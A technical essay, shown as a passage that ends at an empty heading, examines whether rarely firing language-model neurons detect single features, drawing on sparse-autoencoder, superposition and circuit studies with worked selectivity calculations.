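Suppose a neuron in a language model fires whenever any of 20 unrelated features is present, and at no other time. Each feature is present on 0.01% of tokens, and no two are present on the same token, so the neuron fires on 0.2% of tokens. Its coverage of each feature is 100%, but its selectivity for each is 5%, because only one in 20 of its firings is on that feature.

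A perfect detector of one feature that is present on 0.2% of tokens has the same firing rate. If all 20 features raise *w* · *x* by the same amount, the two neurons can also have the same bias and the same distribution of pre-activations. Skew and kurtosis then can't distinguish them either, so telling them apart requires looking at the tokens on which they fire.

The mixed neuron alone doesn't identify which of its 20 features is present, but its activity combined with that of other neurons can. A group of 21 neurons forms 210 pairs, and each neuron belongs to 20 of them. If each of 210 features activates its own pair, and only one feature is present at a time, the two active neurons identify it. The group represents ten times as many features as it has neurons, and every neuron in it fires on 0.2% of tokens.

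The code fails when features occur together. If one feature activates neurons 1 and 2 while another activates neurons 3 and 4, the same four neurons fire as when the features for pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4) are present. If the features are independent and each appears on 0.01% of tokens, they coincide on only about 1% of the tokens that have any of them. If each appeared on 5% of tokens, about ten would be present at once and each neuron would fire on 64% of tokens, making the code useless. Rarity therefore gives a feature's detector a low firing rate and also lets neurons mix features with few errors.

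Another drawback of mixing is that features that share a neuron also share its output vector, so each promotes some of the other's next words, as the "weather" and "school" neurons in OPT illustrated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), an Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, suggests that these side effects may not matter for words that other parts of the model have already made implausible. Adding 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 raises the probability only to about 7 in 100,000. The side effects are larger when the features occur in similar contexts, where each other's next words are plausible.

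Features that never occur together are therefore the best candidates for sharing. In the toy networks, such features tended to point in opposite directions along the same dimension. One neuron in the language model responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Bricken and colleagues note that languages are a natural choice for superposition because they are almost mutually exclusive.

### Mixed neurons in a one-layer language model

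The best-known example from this model is a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. These are hard to describe as one feature. The model had a single MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons and was trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile.

The text of the paper gives no firing rate for the citation and Korean neuron, but it reports that the model's neurons had an activation of zero 54% of the time on randomly chosen excerpts. This implies that the average neuron fired on almost half of the tokens. The estimate is rough, because the corresponding figure for SAE latents, the units that the paper compares with neurons, is 88%. That would imply that latents fire on 12% of tokens, but the paper also puts their typical firing rates between one in 1,000 and one in a million. Still, nothing suggests that the citation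 and Korean neuron fires rarely, so it shows that neurons can mix unrelated features, but not that rarely firing ones do.

The latents came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the layer's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large set. If *x* is the list of neuron activations on a token, the SAE computes

- latent activations: *f* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*_dec) + *b*_enc)
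- reconstruction: *b*_dec + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where each latent *i* has an encoder direction (a row of *W*_enc) that determines what activates it and a decoder direction *d*_i that it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the latents' total activation. Bricken and colleagues mainly examined an SAE with 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron.

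To compare latents with neurons, one of the authors scored samples of both without knowing which were which. He tried to form a hypothesis about each unit from what activated it and which next tokens it promoted, then scored the hypothesis out of 14 for how confident and specific it was and how well it fitted the evidence. Across 412 ranges of activation from 162 units, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

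Automated tests supported the same conclusion. The language model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit, then used it to judge which next tokens the unit would promote. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The comparison left out 460 latents that never fired or fired on fewer than one token in a million, so it doesn't cover the lowest firing rates. The model also had only 512 neurons for all of the Pile, which puts unusually strong pressure on it to mix features, so the median of 0 would be poor evidence about a model like OPT-66B, which has 72 times as many neurons in each layer.

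### One active neuron at a time

Another experiment by the same team bears more directly on rare firing. The team trained models in which only one neuron in the layer was active on each token, the highest possible population sparsity. In a layer of 512 neurons, this gives an average firing rate of about 0.2%. Superposition is impossible in these models because features can't be spread over combinations of neurons, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

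Bricken and colleagues use a small example to explain why a neuron might mix features. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. The model has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. If it fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly after A but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its predictions are better on average, with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

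The same reasoning extends to a layer of many neurons with exactly one active on each token. If the features never overlap and the model predicts as well as it can from the active neuron, then

loss = *H* + *q*₁ ln *q*₁ + *q*₂ ln *q*₂ + …

where *q*_k is the firing rate of neuron *k* and *H* is the entropy of the features, a constant that depends only on how common they are. The loss depends on how often each neuron fires, and it makes no difference whether one feature or several activate it.

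The loss is lowest when all neurons fire equally often, which in a layer of 512 neurons means each fires on about 0.2% of tokens. A feature present on 0.2% of tokens can have its own neuron, but features present on 0.01% must be combined, about twenty to a neuron, and both kinds of neuron then fire at the same rate.

Real layers have many active neurons per token, so this calculation doesn't predict how much mixing they contain. It also depends on cross-entropy loss, since with squared error, mixed and dedicated neurons can do equally well in some cases. But the experiment shows that forcing neurons to fire rarely isn't enough to give each one a single meaning.

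### What the strongest activations hide

Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic under this method, because their other features appear at weaker activations, which the method leaves out.

Suppose that one feature of the 20-feature neuron, the name of a chemical, produces an activation of about 10, while the other 19 each produce about 3. If each feature occurs 1,000 times in a corpus of 10 million tokens, the neuron fires 20,000 times, and the 1,000 strongest firings are all responses to the chemical's name. The neuron will look like a perfect chemical detector to someone who reads the top 20 passages, or even the top 900, although 95% of its firings are responses to other features.

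The neuron fires more weakly for the other features, but those firings add up to 57,000 units of activation, compared with 10,000 for the chemical. Even when each firing is weighted by its strength, only 15% of the neuron's activity is a response to the chemical.

To avoid this problem, Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to each unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. For the neuron above, activations of 3 and 10 fall in different intervals, so the sample would include both kinds. A random sample of firings would give an unbiased estimate of selectivity and could also expose the mixture, but a sample of 20 would miss the chemical 36% of the time. Sampling by interval finds such rare, strong responses more reliably.

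Even a fairly clean unit can be much less specific at weak activations than at strong ones. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic accounts for 81% of all the tokens on which the latent is active, but the share rises from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at activations above 5.

A neuron can also respond to a feature that is missing from its top passages. The latent's decoder direction gave 27 neurons a weight of at least 0.1 in magnitude, but when the researchers looked through the 20 strongest examples for every neuron in the model, they found only one Arabic passage. Those examples alone would suggest that the layer ignores Arabic almost completely.

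If a neuron fires a few hundred times in the test corpus, a researcher can read every firing and doesn't need to sample.

### Latents that fire rarely and have no known meaning

Rare firing doesn't guarantee that an SAE latent has a clear meaning either. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on a different one-layer model, which had 2,048 GELU neurons. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. These latents formed a group clearly separate from the rest and did not seem interpretable. Six of the first eight latents he examined outside this group seemed interpretable.

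Almost all of the rare latents responded to the same thing. For 97.5% of them, the encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average direction (1 would mean identical directions). On one input, 95% of the group fired together. But their decoder directions varied widely, and removing the group barely affected how well the SAE could replace the layer.

Nanda read the inputs that activated the shared direction most and examined its weights, but mostly failed to work out what it meant. A second SAE with different random starting weights learned nearly the same direction, so he suspected that it reflected something real about the model. When he forced a new SAE to avoid the direction, another group of rare latents formed around a different one.

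Bricken and colleagues had found a similar but much smaller group, about 7% of the latents in their main SAE. They report that almost none were interpretable and think the group is an artifact of how SAEs train.

A reader of Nanda's post proposed that the rare latents are dying. The penalty on activation pushes a useless latent to fire as rarely as possible, but its encoder weights change only when it fires, so the decline slows as it fires less. If one direction makes a latent fire least on the data, all the useless latents will converge on it, and their few firings will have no common meaning. This explains the shared direction well, but it also predicts that these latents will fire less over time, and Nanda saw their firing rates drift upward late in training. That drift is hard to interpret because he had been resetting the rarest latents at intervals.

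These units are latents, and a high share of meaningless units among rare latents doesn't imply a similar share among rare neurons, because ordinary language model training has no explicit penalty on activation. The rare latents also don't support the mixing account, since nobody has shown that their shared direction combines several features. They do show that a unit can almost never fire and still lack a specific, understandable meaning.

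Nanda's results for the ordinary latents are more relevant to superposition. He checked how much of each latent's decoder direction came from a few neurons. About 4% of the latents relied mainly on one neuron, another 4% relied on two to ten, and the other 92% were spread more widely. If the latents correspond to features that the model uses, most of its features don't have their own neurons. He couldn't rule out that the SAE had added noise to directions that really involved fewer neurons.

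### Sparse circuits in the neuron basis

Results like these persuaded many researchers to study SAE latents instead of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this was premature. They compared neurons with latents by counting how many of each are needed to account for a particular behavior.

The behavior was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers measured the difference between the scores of the two verbs in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with gated neurons. They then looked for a circuit, a small set of units that produces this difference, and judged it in two ways:

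- faithfulness = (score with only the circuit intact − baseline) ÷ (normal score − baseline)
- completeness = (score with only the circuit removed − baseline) ÷ (normal score − baseline)

Here "score" means the difference between the two verbs, and the baseline is the score with every unit removed. Removing a unit means fixing it at its average activation over the dataset. Suppose the normal score is 4.5 and the baseline is 0.5. If the score is 4.3 with the circuit alone and 0.7 with the circuit removed, faithfulness is 95% and completeness is 5%. A perfect circuit would have 100% faithfulness and 0% completeness.

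Part of the case against neurons arose because earlier studies based the comparison on the MLP layer's output, after the neurons' contributions had been added together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons were still somewhat less sparse than latents when units were chosen with Integrated Gradients, a standard method that averages the effect of small changes over several steps. RelP, a newer method that estimates each unit's effect in a single pass by treating the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers, removed this difference.

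With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two. The model has about 459,000 neurons. Tests on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters supported the same conclusion.

In a second experiment, the researchers traced how a chat-tuned version of Llama answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group led it to name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

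This is good evidence that neurons are a more useful unit of analysis than the one-layer results suggested. It doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because the size of a circuit measures how many neurons matter for one behavior, not how many behaviors one neuron matters for. In the code with 21 neurons and 210 features, the circuit for each feature contains only two neurons, yet both have a selectivity of 5%.

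The test sentences also follow four fixed templates. A neuron that responds to plural subjects, Korean text and HTTP requests would look like a pure plural detector on these sentences, since the other two features never occur in them. The researchers also removed neurons by fixing them at their average, so any contribution a neuron makes equally on every test sentence remains after its removal and is not counted as part of the circuit.

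The Dallas experiment depends partly on neuron descriptions that a language model wrote after seeing each neuron's strongest activations, and this kind of evidence can make a neuron that mixes features look as if it detects only one. One neuron in the group for saying "Austin" is described as "words ending in 'un'", so it probably has other roles besides the one in this circuit. Arora and colleagues also record whether each neuron's activation was positive or negative. A gated neuron could respond to one feature with positive activations and to another with negative ones, much as two features shared a dimension in the toy networks.

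The study doesn't report how often the neurons in its circuits fire on ordinary text. To test whether the rarely firing ones mix several features, researchers would need to trace circuits for many unrelated behaviors, count how often the same neuron appears, and then read a sample of the passages in a general corpus where it fires.

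## Whether firing rate predicts selectivity

Reading the passages that activate a neuron is slow, so a quick-to-compute measure that predicted the neuron's selectivity would be useful. A neuron's firing rate depends on how common its feature is as well as on how accurately the neuron detects it. Firing rate could still serve as that measure if neurons that fire rarely were usually more selective than neurons that fire often.

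### Real detections and stray firings

Besides its coverage of a feature, a neuron has a stray rate, which is the share of tokens without the feature on which it fires anyway. Tokens with the feature contribute coverage × base rate to the firing rate, and all other tokens contribute stray rate × (1 − base rate). Therefore

firing rate = coverage × base rate + stray rate × (1 − base rate)

The equation that linked selectivity, coverage and base rate earlier then gives

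selectivity = coverage × base rate ÷ firing rate

The table applies these equations to two invented neurons, one that detects a rare word and one that detects commas.

| | Rare-word neuron | Comma neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% | 4% |
| Coverage | 95% | 95% |
| Stray rate | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Firing rate | 0.145% | 3.9% |
| Selectivity | 66% | 98% |

The comma neuron fires 27 times as often as the rare-word neuron, yet it is more selective. Its stray rate, the rate at which it fires on irrelevant tokens, is twice as high, but commas are so common that its correct firings outnumber its stray ones by about 40 to 1. The ratio for the rare-word neuron is less than 2 to 1. To match the comma neuron's selectivity, the rare-word neuron's stray rate would have to fall to about 0.0024%, or one token in 42,000.

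Firing rate and selectivity can therefore rise together or move in opposite directions, depending on what differs between the neurons. All the neurons in the next table have 95% coverage.

| What differs | Base rate | Stray rate | Firing rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.19% | 49% |
| | 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 91% |
| | 10% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 99% |
| Stray rate | 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 91% |
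| | 1% | 1% | 1.9% | 49% |
| | 1% | 10% | 10.9% | 9% |

Neurons that fire often will be more selective than those that fire rarely if a model's neurons differ mainly in how common their features are, but less selective if they differ mainly in their stray rates (how often they fire when their feature is absent). Real neurons presumably differ in both, and training may give detectors of rare features lower stray rates by making their biases more negative. We can only find out which effect is larger by measuring.

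### Correlations with interpretability scores

Two studies from 2023 come close to a direct test, although neither measured selectivity and only one looked at how often units fire. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They scored each latent in three steps:

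- GPT-4 read five passages that strongly activated the latent and wrote a description of what the latent responds to.
- GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activations on five other strongly activating passages and five random ones.
- The correlation between the predicted and actual activations was the latent's interpretability score.

The researchers then compared these scores with the shape of each latent's activation distribution, across all layers and five sizes of SAE. They report correlations of 0.20 with skew and 0.15 with kurtosis in their table, but 0.19 and 0.24 in their text. Even a correlation of 0.24 would account for only about 6% of the variation in interpretability. Average activation had a correlation of −0.09, so latents with lower average activation tended to score very slightly higher.

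Skew is a rough proxy for rarity here. For a unit that outputs 1 on some tokens and 0 on the rest, skew is 2.7 at a firing rate of 10%, 9.8 at 1% and 31.6 at 0.1%. The skew of pre-activations behaves differently and can fall as a feature becomes rarer. But skew also rises if a few of a latent's activations are much stronger than the others, so we can't infer from the weak correlation how strongly interpretability is related to firing rate itself.

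The scoring method also leaves out the rarest latents. It uses 50,000 passages of 64 tokens and skips any latent whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of them. A latent that fires less than about once per 160,000 tokens would therefore usually have no score.

Cunningham and colleagues found latents that activate only on periods, on newlines or on the word "the", which are all very common tokens. These latents are among the cleanest in the study, so a unit can be both clean and frequently active. They picked these examples because their display method works only for latents that respond to few distinct tokens, so the examples don't show how typical such latents are.

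Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested the relationship with human judges. They sampled 767 units from nine image networks and recruited more than 1,900 people online. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Thirty people judged each unit, and the share who answered correctly was its interpretability score. The networks averaged about 80% when the examples were natural images, compared with 50% for guessing.

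The researchers expected units that fire sparsely to be easier to understand, because such units might respond to one particular visual feature. They measured sparseness both as the share of positions in an image where the unit's activation was zero or below, averaged over a standard set of test images, and as the share of images in which the unit was not active at any position. The position-level measure had a weak and not statistically significant relationship with interpretability, and the image-level measure showed no strong relationship either.

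The position-level measure is 100% minus the firing rate, so this is the closest evidence on the question. But it concerns vision, and the test had limited power. With 30 answers per unit and a true score of 80%, each measured score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which weakens any measured correlation. Within one network of 84 units, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be significant at the 5% level. The test could easily have missed a relationship as weak as the one in Pythia.

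Neither score measures selectivity. The main image test used only the most and least activating images in the collection, which can hide what makes a unit fire more weakly. When Zimmermann and colleagues made the test slightly harder in two of the networks by choosing images at the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply. People who could recognize a unit's strongest activations often didn't understand its general behavior.

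### Enforcing sparsity during training

Another approach is to train networks with different levels of sparsity and compare their neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In their main model, each MLP layer has 8,192 ReLU neurons, and a rule called TopK keeps the eight largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. "Sparse" here means population sparsity, and keeping eight of 8,192 activations implies an average firing rate of about 0.1%.

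To score interpretability, the researchers sampled 100 neurons and had GPT-4o mini describe each one from its strongest activations. The same model then used the description to sort 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron, into active and silent. The score is the share it sorted correctly:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
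| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | No limit | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |

Guessing would score 0.5. Making the dense network 32 times wider raised the score by about 0.10, and limiting the number of active neurons at the same width raised it by another 0.20. The researchers also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand at several levels of activation and found a specific concept for each. One responds to planning verbs, another to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

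This is the best experimental evidence that sparsity can make neurons easier to interpret. But the paper compares whole models and doesn't relate each neuron's firing rate to its score, so it doesn't show that firing rates identify the most interpretable neurons within a model.

The scoring method may also favor neurons that fire rarely. Take two neurons with 100% selectivity and 50% coverage, one for a feature present on 0.1% of tokens and one for a feature present on 40%. If the silent examples come from random text, the rare feature will appear in almost none of them, so a correct description will score nearly 100%. The common feature will appear in a quarter of its neuron's silent examples. Predictions based on a correct description will wrongly mark those examples as active, lowering the score to 87.5%. This could explain part of the gap between the sparse and dense models, even if their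 neurons were equally selective.

A low firing rate may not be enough to make a neuron selective, since neurons were still polysemantic when Bricken and colleagues allowed only one of 512 to be active per token. The Sparse Transformer's neurons fire half as often on average, but its layers have 16 times as many neurons and its text covers a much narrower range of subjects. Selectivity may depend more on how many features each neuron has to represent than on how rarely it fires.

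Korznikov and colleagues then studied what happens when the same computation has to fit into fewer neurons. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of one layer's 8,192-neuron MLP, which it did with an error of about 8%. To see how the neurons corresponded, they measured the average activity of each neuron in the copy when a given original neuron was active, and did the same in reverse. About 80% of an original neuron's association was with roughly 20 neurons in the copy, while 80% of a copy neuron's association was with roughly 150 originals. For one neuron in the copy, the four most influential originals responded to the unrelated words "own", "they", "together" and "upon".

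If those 150 original neurons each fired independently on 0.1% of tokens, a neuron that responded to all of them would fire on about 14% of tokens. So in this comparison, mixed neurons would probably fire more often, as the detector account predicts. The paper doesn't report the copy's firing rates, so this is only an inference.

Firing rates can also change a great deal without affecting how well a model predicts text. Across their 35 models, the researchers fitted the equation

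loss = 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

where *M* is the number of neurons divided by the width of the residual stream (256) and *K* is the number active per token. According to this fit, a model that allows 64 active neurons per token would match the main model's loss with about 3,600 neurons per layer. Its average firing rate would be 1.8%, about 18 times that of the main model, although both learned from the same stories.

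### More interpretability with less sparsity

*Self-Ablating Transformers: More Interpretability, Less Sparsity* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. The researchers also trained small models on TinyStories. During training, extra gates selected the *k* most relevant units in each layer and turned off the others. The researchers trained the models to predict text both with and without this restriction, then removed the gates.

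In one of these models, with *k* set to 2, automated descriptions of the neurons had an average score of 0.46, compared with 0.41 in an ordinary model. The score is the correlation between a neuron's activations and those a language model predicts from the description. Other results also pointed to greater specialization. For example, neurons in the last four layers responded to between three and six types of token, compared with seven or eight in the ordinary model. Perplexity rose from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97 in the models trained this way.

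The "less sparsity" in the subtitle refers to a rise in the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. The paper is inconsistent about which values were summed. They are activations in the introduction but the model's weights in the description of the method, and neither sum is a firing rate.

If the figure describes weights, it doesn't measure activity. If it describes activations, it combines how often neurons fire with how strongly they fire. A neuron that outputs 0.1 on every token has the same average as one that outputs 10 on 1% of tokens. Doubling every activation also doubles the L1 norm without changing any ReLU neuron's firing rate. The gates may have made neurons fire less often but more strongly. The results of Ferrao and colleagues are therefore compatible with those from the Sparse Transformer, and are not evidence that frequently firing neurons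 are easier to interpret.

### Neurons whose correct features are known

A researcher has to guess which feature a language model neuron detects before measuring its selectivity. The artificial clustered data that Abedsoltan and colleagues used removes this problem because the true clusters are known. The clusters are also equally common, so every neuron that specializes in one has a feature with the same base rate. Differences in selectivity therefore can't result from some features being rarer than others.

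The relevant directions of the 25 clusters described earlier were all perpendicular. The researchers also used 50 clusters whose directions could overlap, and 50 clusters in which the correct output depended on three directions instead of one. The table shows the share of neurons specialized by weight that passed the energy test, which requires more than half of a neuron's activation energy to come from its own cluster.

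| Activation function | 25 clusters | 50 clusters | 50 clusters, three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 66% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GELU | 46% | 65% | 80% |
| ReGLU | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| SwiGLU | 72% | 69% | 57% |

The share of specialized neurons that pass the test depends heavily on the activation function and, except with ReGLU, on the data. With SwiGLU, the most relevant function for current language models, 28% to 43% of specialized neurons failed. On average, a third to two fifths of a specialized SwiGLU neuron's energy came from other clusters. ReGLU, which has a similar gate but returns exact zeros, did much better.

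Passing the energy test doesn't guarantee high selectivity either. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on 2% of inputs, all from its own cluster, and 0.5 on another 30%, all from other clusters. About 96% of its energy comes from its own cluster, but only 6% of its firings do. Raising the threshold to 1 would lower its firing rate from 32% to 2% and raise its selectivity to 100%, without changing anything the neuron has learned.

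Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that, with suitable data and very small starting weights, ReLU neurons line up with a single cluster early in training. The proof concerns the direction of the weights, so it doesn't show that the neurons fire only on that cluster. The paper reports activation energy, not firing rates, but its data would be well suited to testing whether the two are related.

### Units that fire often and still have a meaning

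If a low firing rate indicated selectivity, units that fire often should be hard to interpret. Many researchers suspected that dense SAE latents were hard to interpret and might be artifacts of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examined latents that activate on more than 10% of tokens in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one of the model's last layers. They then removed the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations and trained another SAE on what was left, which had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of less active latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's own activations that is present on a large share of tokens.

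Several groups had recognizable functions:

- Some track how far the current token is from the beginning of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Some separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
- Some raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

Among the letter latents, one for R fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Another, for words beginning with "sl", fires on 0.6% of tokens, and 95 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with S. The first fires about 27 times as often as the second, but their effects are about equally focused. Part of this similarity comes from selection, because the researchers included only latents for which at least 90 of the 100 tokens shared a first letter.

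In the layer examined, 114 of the SAE's more than 15,000 latents passed this test, and 21 of those were dense. This means 20% of the dense latents passed, compared with only about 0.6% of the others. Dense latents were therefore over 30 times as likely as other latents to have this kind of focused effect. The test covers one kind of output in one late layer, and doesn't measure what activates a latent.

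Some dense latents track different things in different texts, so they have no fixed feature for which to measure selectivity. A pair of latents in a middle layer distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues activated latents like these, the model's continuations shifted toward the topic that the latent had tracked in that text. A language model judge could usually match the continuation to examples from the same text, and about 2% to 5% of cases were unclear. When the examples came from other texts, 53% to 80% were unclear. Such latents would look unselective on a large corpus, even though each may track something specific within a single document.

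The researchers explained less than half of the dense latents, suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser features, and studied latents rather than neurons. Still, their results are good evidence that a high firing rate doesn't mean a unit lacks a specific function.

### Comparing firing rates between languages

Researchers who look for language-specific neurons compare how often a neuron fires in each language, rather than asking whether it fires rarely. Tang and colleagues introduced one such method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), in 2024. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues applied it to several models, including Llama 3.1 8B, in *Language Arithmetics* (2025).

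The method measures the neuron's firing rate *r*_i in each language *i* and divides it by the sum of the rates in all languages. The resulting shares *q*_i add up to 1, and their entropy is

LAPE = −(*q*₁ ln *q*₁ + *q*₂ ln *q*₂ + …)

A neuron that fires in only one language has an entropy of zero. Entropy is highest, at ln *n*, when a neuron fires equally often in all *n* languages. For five languages, the maximum is 1.61 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms).

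| Invented neuron | Rate in German | Rate in each of four other languages | Average rate | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare in every language | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.61 |
| Common in German | 30% | 1% | 6.8% | 0.53 |

The neuron that fires on 0.3% of tokens in every language has the highest possible entropy, so by this measure it is not language-specific. The low-entropy neuron fires about 23 times as often on average. If it fired on 0.3% of German tokens and 0.01% of tokens in each other language, its LAPE would still be 0.53, because multiplying all the rates by the same number leaves each language's share of the total unchanged.

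This also makes LAPE unreliable for neurons that almost never fire. A neuron that fires once on the German sample and never on the others has an entropy of zero, although a single firing can't show a preference for German. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore rank only neurons whose activation in at least one language exceeds the 95th percentile of all the values. They count a neuron as specific to a language only if its firing rate there passes a similar threshold.

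These cutoffs may exclude most neurons that fire rarely. Kargaran and colleagues measured firing rates in Llama 3.1 8B on English and programming languages, and the 95th percentile was about 55%. If the cutoff for natural languages were similar, a neuron would have to fire on more than half of a language's tokens to count as specific to that language. A standard procedure for finding specialized neurons would then exclude almost every neuron whose low firing rate suggests it is specialized.

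The neurons that pass seem to be related to language. In the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, Gurgurov and colleagues found 681 for Chinese, 781 for Hindi and 1,492 for Tibetan. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total, as one would expect if some neurons respond to features the two languages have in common.

LAPE measures a neuron's selectivity between languages, so it can't show whether the neuron detects a language as a whole. A neuron that fires only on 20 unrelated German words has an entropy of zero, and so does one that fires throughout German text but in no other language. A researcher would have to read the German text where a neuron fires to find out what it responds to.

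### The missing test

None of these studies plots selectivity against firing rate for the neurons of a modern language model. Such a test would need a model with gated neurons, a varied corpus and a fixed activation threshold. Within each layer, researchers could group neurons by firing rate, for example from 0.001% to 0.01% and from 0.01% to 0.1%, and draw the same number from each group. Comparing within layers matters because in OPT both token detectors and low firing rates are concentrated in the first half of the network, so a correlation across the whole model could just reflect differences between layers.

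For each neuron, the researchers would take a random sample of its firings from many documents, including weak firings. They would write a description of the neuron's feature from half of the sample, then measure selectivity as the share of the other half that matches the description. They would then search ordinary text for the same feature to find its base rate and the neuron's coverage. With 50 firings in the second half, the standard error of each neuron's selectivity would be at most about 7 percentage points. The researchers would need about 200 neurons to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between firing rate and selectivity at the 5% significance level.

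The comparison should also match neurons by the base rates of their features, but the results would need careful interpretation. The equation for selectivity can be rearranged as

selectivity ÷ coverage = base rate ÷ firing rate

Suppose two neurons are each thought to detect a feature that occurs on 1% of tokens. The first fires on 1% of tokens, with 50% selectivity and 50% coverage. The second fires on only 0.1% of tokens, so its selectivity must be ten times its coverage. It could have 100% selectivity and 10% coverage, or 10% selectivity and 1% coverage. Comparing neurons whose features are equally common would show whether neurons that fire less often than their features occur are more selective or just miss more of those occurrences.

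An unmatched comparison would answer the practical question, because a researcher who knows only a neuron's firing rate doesn't know the base rate of its feature. If the detector account is right, selectivity should be clearly higher in the groups of neurons that fire least. If many of these neurons respond to a mix of features, even a good single description of each neuron should miss many of the firings in those groups.

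A smaller version could be run now, because Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 of their models, including dense ones. Anyone could measure each neuron's firing rate and selectivity on the same children's stories. This would at least show whether the two are related when the text is simple and the number of active neurons is known.

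## What rarely firing neurons do to the model's output

Knowing what makes a neuron fire isn't enough to know how it affects the model's predictions. A neuron that fires on a single word may help with something the model has to do for every word. It's also possible for a neuron to fire in many kinds of context but affect only a few possible next tokens.

### Two ways to study a neuron's effect

A researcher can use a neuron's output weights to estimate which tokens it directly promotes or suppresses. The model scores each possible next token *t* by taking the dot product of the final residual stream and a vector *u*_t. A neuron with activation *a* and output vector *v* directly changes that score by about *a* × (*v* · *u*_t). The researcher can then rank the tokens from most promoted to most suppressed by computing *v* · *u*_t for each one, which requires only the model's weights.

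With this method, Gurnee and colleagues found three common patterns in the later layers of GPT-2:

- Prediction neurons raise the scores of a few related tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050.
- Suppression neurons lower the scores of a few related tokens, such as those that contain an opening parenthesis.
- Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering the others.

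Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one they suppress. The researchers suggest that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain. Someone who looked only at when a year-suppressing neuron fires would probably conclude that it predicts years, when it actually makes them less likely.

Reading a neuron's weights shows only its direct effect on the scores, not what later layers do with its output or how much the model relies on it. Ablation can measure both. Researchers replace the neuron's activation with zero or with its average, run the rest of the model, and record how the loss changes. For one token, the loss in nats is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

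Replacing a neuron's activation with zero or with its average makes little difference if the neuron rarely fires. If a ReLU neuron outputs 5 on 0.1% of tokens and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.005, so the two replacements are almost the same. But if a neuron outputs about 5 on every token, replacing its activation with the average changes almost nothing, while replacing it with zero removes a constant that later layers may depend on. Zero ablation can therefore make frequently firing neurons look more important than average ablation does.

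### Detectors that suppress their own triggers

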